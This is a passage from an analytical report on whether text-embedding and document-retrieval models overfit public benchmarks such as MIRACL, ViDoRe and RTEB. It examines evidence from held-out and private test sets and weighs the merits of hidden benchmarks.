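Yu, Merrick and colleagues (2024), in *Arctic-Embed 2.0*, used CLEF, an old and little-used test set, to look for overfitting to MIRACL, a popular one. MIRACL covers Wikipedia in 18 languages, and many developers, including Yu and colleagues, use its training set. CLEF dates from evaluation campaigns held between 2000 and 2003, consists of news articles, and has no training set. Yu and colleagues used its English, French, Italian, German and Spanish parts, which have 947 queries in total.

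MIRACL and CLEF cover different languages, so the table uses MIRACL's average for English, French, Spanish and German, the closest match to CLEF. Scores are nDCG@10 in points:

| Model | MIRACL, four languages | CLEF | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 56.8 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 54.0 | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Multilingual E5, base | 50.9 | 43.2 | 7.7 |
| GTE Multilingual, base | 52.3 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
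| Arctic-Embed 2.0, medium | 55.2 | 53.4 | 1.8 |
| Arctic-Embed 2.0, large | 55.8 | 54.1 | 1.7 |

BGE-M3 has the highest MIRACL score and the lowest CLEF score. Yu and colleagues suggest that the E5, GTE and BGE models may have overfitted to MIRACL or Wikipedia. A month later, in the GitHub discussion of x-tabdeveloping's leaderboard filter, Merrick cited this as evidence of overfitting.

Part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks comes from the languages they cover. Over all 18 MIRACL languages, the rank correlation with CLEF for these six models is −0.60. Over the four matched languages it is −0.03, so the rankings are no longer reversed, but they still don't agree. With only six models, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

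Subtracting the large Arctic model's drop from BGE-M3's leaves 14.1 points, but this doesn't properly correct the comparison, because Arctic, like BGE-M3, was trained on MIRACL. Arctic's pretraining also included news, with headlines as queries and articles as documents, which probably helped it on CLEF. CLEF includes long articles, and the E5 models could process only the first 512 tokens of each, while the other models could process up to 8,192. This limit may explain some of E5's drop but none of BGE-M3's.

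An experiment in the paper's appendix is better evidence about exposure. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of their own model with and without MIRACL's non-English training data, using a shortened training procedure. They did this for three combinations of base model and pretraining data. The table shows how many points the MIRACL data added:

| Base model and pretraining data | MIRACL, all languages | MIRACL, four languages | CLEF | MTEB retrieval |
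|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, English | +15.4 | +9.0 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Multilingual, English | +10.2 | +3.9 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Multilingual, multilingual | +6.4 | +1.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on MIRACL. On matched languages, MIRACL scores rose by 7.7, 3.6 and 1.6 points more than CLEF scores. The 1.6-point difference is the most relevant to a finished multilingual model, because it comes from a version that had learned the languages before it was trained on any MIRACL data.

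In the experiment, training on MIRACL's data slightly raised CLEF scores, so it probably didn't cause BGE-M3's low CLEF score in the first table. If that data adds about two points to a multilingual model's MIRACL score, most of the 14-point difference from Arctic must come from something else, such as pretraining data. BGE-M3's developers may have trained more heavily on MIRACL, but the data would have to add several times as many points to their model's score to explain the difference.

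### Two versions of ViDoRe

Models quickly saturated the first ViDoRe benchmark for document images. ColPali, the model released with it, averaged 81.3 nDCG@5, and later models passed 90. *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* (Macé, Loison and Faysse, 2025) presented a replacement with new documents and harder queries. To keep the queries from copying a document's wording, a model wrote them from limited information about the document, such as a summary. People then filtered the queries.

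The best model in their results averaged 59.9 on the new version, about 30 points below the best scores on the old one. They designed the new version to be harder, so the drop is weak evidence about exposure. *NanoVDR* (2026) lists best scores of 59 to 65 on the second version and 57 to 59 on the third.

Macé and colleagues instead plotted each model's score on the second version against its score on the first. Rankings were similar, and most models followed the same trend. This plot makes the corrected comparison with the whole group as the control, since a model well below the trend has lost more than its peers. Three models did fall below it: colSmol-256M, colSmol-500M and a multilingual version of ColQwen2.5 from Metric-AI. Macé and colleagues described them as slightly overfitted to their training distribution.

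Language, rather than overfitting, could plausibly explain the results for two of the three models. The second version tests each dataset again with queries translated into several languages. On the economics and biomedical datasets, whose original queries are in English, adding the translations lowered the average by about 23 points for colSmol-256M and 13 for colSmol-500M. The Metric-AI model lost about 5 points, and ColQwen2.5-v0.2, one of the two highest-scoring models, lost about 3. Macé and colleagues also report that models with fewer than a billion parameters, and those trained only in English, did worse on the new version. The case for overfitting is therefore strongest for the Metric-AI model, although its average of 56.4 was only 3.5 points below the best.

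Small datasets add uncertainty. The new version's documents on insurance terms came with only 18 queries, and the maintainers later withdrew them for copyright reasons.

### New public test sets

A new benchmark may contain familiar material, because its makers may have assembled it from older data. Killingback and Zamani note that MAIR, a large collection of retrieval tasks with written instructions, takes many of its tasks from BEIR. A developer who trained on BEIR's training splits has therefore trained for part of MAIR. CRUMB also reuses published datasets, including medical searches from TREC's 2021 and 2022 evaluations and programming problems from APPS. It also provides validation queries for every task, and developers who tune their models on these become familiar with the benchmark in another way.

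CRUMB's results are partial evidence against the idea that the leaderboard leaders' high scores come only from familiarity with the test, but the results don't identify any model as overfitted. GTE-Qwen2-7B, which Killingback and Zamani chose for its high MTEB ranking, also had the best average on CRUMB. The large Arctic model did best of the open models on CLEF but averaged only 18.2 on CRUMB, though it is also less than a twentieth the size of GTE-Qwen2-7B. Doing well on one unseen benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

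Using a test released after a model's training-data cutoff partly guards against the model having seen it. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) uses SkillRet, a test in which models search 6,660 candidates for skills that a software agent could use. SkillRet appeared after the training-data cutoffs of every model in the paper's experiments, so its 4,997 queries and their labels could not have been in the training data in published form. Anyone can rerun such a test, but later models may have trained on it, and even existing models may have seen older text that it contains.

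Researchers can also alter the items in a familiar benchmark, as *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) does with MTEB tasks. On Banking77, where models classify bank customers' questions, four models lost between 4.8 and 12.5 points when tested on altered items. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 1.3 points, so the models did differ in how much they lost. However, this task tests classification rather than retrieval, and the altered questions still come from the same dataset. A large loss could mean that a model had memorised the original wording or that it is generally sensitive to wording.

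### RTEB's open and hidden datasets

RTEB includes private datasets in an attempt to solve the problem. Hugging Face announced the beta version on October 1, 2025, and MTEB's maintainers run it. The launch post lists 20 open datasets, which anyone can download, and 13 private ones. Most of the datasets concern law, finance, healthcare or programming. The open datasets include FreshStack, a collection of technical questions and documents.

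For the private datasets, the maintainers published only descriptions, statistics and a few example queries with their documents. They ran the tests themselves and promised not to publish models trained on this data. They also promised to test models on it only through public channels, so that no company could get private feedback.

The launch post presented a large drop from the open to the private datasets as a sign of overfitting. It reported that some models already showed a "notable drop" and included a chart of the drops, but the text doesn't name the models or give the size of the drops.

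A reader objected in the comments that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets, while multilingual models did better. The lists in the launch post support this objection. Only four of the 20 open datasets are wholly or mostly in languages other than English, compared with seven of the 13 private ones:

| RTEB datasets at launch | Open | Private |
|---|---|---|
| English text or program code | 16 | 6 |
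| Other languages or multilingual | 4 | 7 |
| Share in other languages | 20% | 54% |

Suppose an English-only model scores 60 on every dataset in the first row and 20 on every dataset in the second. It would average 52.0 on the open part and 38.5 on the private part, a drop of 13.5 points without any exposure. A multilingual model that scores 50 on every dataset wouldn't drop at all. One of the post's authors replied that RTEB also has an English subset, and comparing models only on that subset would remove most of this problem.

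The private datasets were not harder for everyone. stephantul published results for four static embedding models, which use a fixed vector for each token regardless of context. All four scored much higher on the private part:

| Static model | RTEB version | Open | Private | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion-base-8m | English | 24.11 | 37.45 | 13.34 |
| static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1 | English | 29.09 | 44.48 | 15.39 |
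| potion-multilingual-128m | Multilingual | 23.23 | 36.63 | 13.40 |
| static-similarity-mrl-multilingual-v1 | Multilingual | 24.54 | 43.73 | 19.19 |

A model with equal scores on both parts loses at least 13 points relative to these models, but they may not be suitable controls. They are much weaker than the leading models and may depend more on shared words. Hugging Face warns in its post that about half of RTEB's datasets come from question-answering data, in which the question and the passage often share words. A fair test for overfitting in a large model would use unexposed models of similar strength.

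stephantul had expected the two potion models to generalize better, because they learned by imitating a larger model instead of training on labelled tasks. The results went the other way. In the multilingual pair, the supervised model led by only 1.3 points on the open part but by 7.1 on the private part. Judged by the open scores alone, the two would have looked almost equal.

### Public sources behind the hidden datasets

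A hidden dataset can still contain text that models have trained on. RTEB's maintainers described where much of the private data came from:

| Private dataset | Source |
|---|---|
| EnglishFinance1 | TAT-QA, a public set of questions about financial tables and text |
| EnglishFinance4 | FiQA, Stanford's Alpaca data and 1,300 pairs written with GPT-3.5 |
| JapaneseCode1 | Japanese questions from the CoNaLa coding challenge |
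| German1 | Several public collections of dialogues |
| FrenchLegal1 | Tax cases from a public archive of French court decisions |
| Code1 | Functions from public GitHub repositories |

EnglishFinance4 is the clearest problem for anyone studying exposure to BEIR. A model trained on FiQA's training split may have seen some of EnglishFinance4's questions and answers, and a model not trained on that split will still have seen them if it trained on the same web posts. The two financial datasets would also matter most to the bank in the earlier example.

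This kind of overlap makes $D$ underestimate exposure. If a model trained on FiQA keeps its advantage on the hidden test, its score falls less than it would on new data. A small drop on RTEB's private part is therefore weaker evidence of generalization than it seems.

Test items need to be new to the model, and secrecy alone does not ensure that. *Position* (2025), which argues for evaluating models through AI competitions, favors tests in which no item is too similar to any training example. RTEB's maintainers could have collected new documents and written new queries for every private dataset, but that would have cost far more than converting existing data.

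### The removal of the private scores

Early in 2026, the maintainers removed the column of private scores from RTEB's results table. After this change to the MTEB code, the ranking and the displayed mean used only the open datasets. The leaderboard ranks models by Borda count, which combines their placings on the individual tasks.

A notice described the removal as temporary. The notice was still on *RTEB Multilingual*, the MTEB leaderboard's page for the full benchmark, on November 30, 2026, along with instructions for submitting results on private tasks. The Nvidia models that led RTEB at that time were therefore probably ranked on the open datasets alone.

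The maintainers did not explain the decision in the notice or the code, but referred readers to GitHub issues 3902 and 3934, the second of which is the announcement. This report does not establish the reasons, which would affect how to read the earlier results. A leak of the hidden data would cast doubt on private scores that people had already cited, but a shortage of staff to run the tests would not.

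The change removed the only part of RTEB that could reveal a gap between public and hidden results. The remaining benchmark is public and includes MIRACL, whose training set many developers use. Outside researchers already had a reason to rely on the open part, because they can run it themselves. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, published in February 2026, reports RTEB results only for 16 open datasets.

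### The case for and against hidden test sets

Public test sets become less useful as developers learn what is in them. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI gave this as its reason for no longer reporting scores on that coding benchmark. A hidden test set prevents developers from training on it directly and makes it harder to pick a model by trial and error. On a public benchmark, as stephantul notes, developers can run these trials in private and disclose only the tricks that worked.

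Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, use results from economics to support secrecy in benchmarks. They treat evaluation as a game between the benchmark's maker and the model's developer, who decides how to spend effort after learning the rules. In most of the economic models they review, hiding part of the evaluation or making it random discourages effort that raises the score without improving the product. The result depends on how developers would respond to a public test. If training for it also improves the product, openness can be preferable.

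Their main objection to private benchmarks is that outsiders have to trust the organizations that run them, which may sell services to the companies they test. They therefore recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the benchmark measures, how scoring works and the evidence that it is valid. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way. RTEB came close to this design, but developers who know that one of its private datasets comes from TAT-QA can train on TAT-QA.

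Public data also lets outsiders catch testers' mistakes. When Macé and colleagues ran Voyage's closed model on the first ViDoRe benchmark, they got slightly lower scores than Voyage had reported. They suspect this was because they had shrunk the page images to save time. They could notice the difference only because Voyage had run the same public test. On a hidden test, Voyage would have had no result of its own to compare, and the lower score could have been mistaken for a sign of overfitting.

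Errors in the labels are just as hard to find. RTEB's maintainers used BM25 to help choose some of the relevant documents in their private German legal dataset, and acknowledged a slight risk of bias. Outsiders can't measure how much this favors models that match words, because they don't have the labels.

The third difficulty is giving developers equal access. Anyone can run a public test at any time, but developers who want a hidden score must wait for someone to run it. Keeping a leaderboard with hidden tests current takes substantial work, as stephantul points out, and in this case Enevoldsen ran the four static models. Developers who can submit many versions also have an advantage, since they learn something about the hidden data from each score.

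Closed models create another inequality because the maintainers must send the hidden queries and documents to the company that sells the model, whereas they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. Truong and colleagues warn that companies can log this material and that it may end up in later training data. It would help if companies deleted the logs or promised not to use them, but the maintainers could not easily check that they had done so.

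Companies can also help make the benchmarks they compete on. *ViDoRe V3* (2026) acknowledges contributions from Nvidia, which tests its own retrieval models on ViDoRe. Such help is not evidence of bias, and a company may be the only one willing to pay for thousands of careful relevance judgments. The help is easier to accept when outsiders can inspect the data.

Using both open and hidden datasets, as RTEB originally did, offsets some of these weaknesses. Outsiders can use the open part to check that the maintainers have run a model correctly, and the hidden part to look for gains on the open part that don't carry over. For the comparison to work, the two parts should have the same mix of languages and tasks, and the hidden part should consist of new material. Publishing scores for each hidden dataset would also let readers exclude any with a known connection to a model's training data.

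The most relevant hidden test for a buyer is one made from the buyer's own documents. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* quoted Tom Aarsen, one of RTEB's authors, who advised people to use their own tests if they could but noted that "not everyone has that data ready". The bank could have its advisers judge results for a few hundred real customer questions. By the calculation above, 50 questions would reveal only large differences between models.
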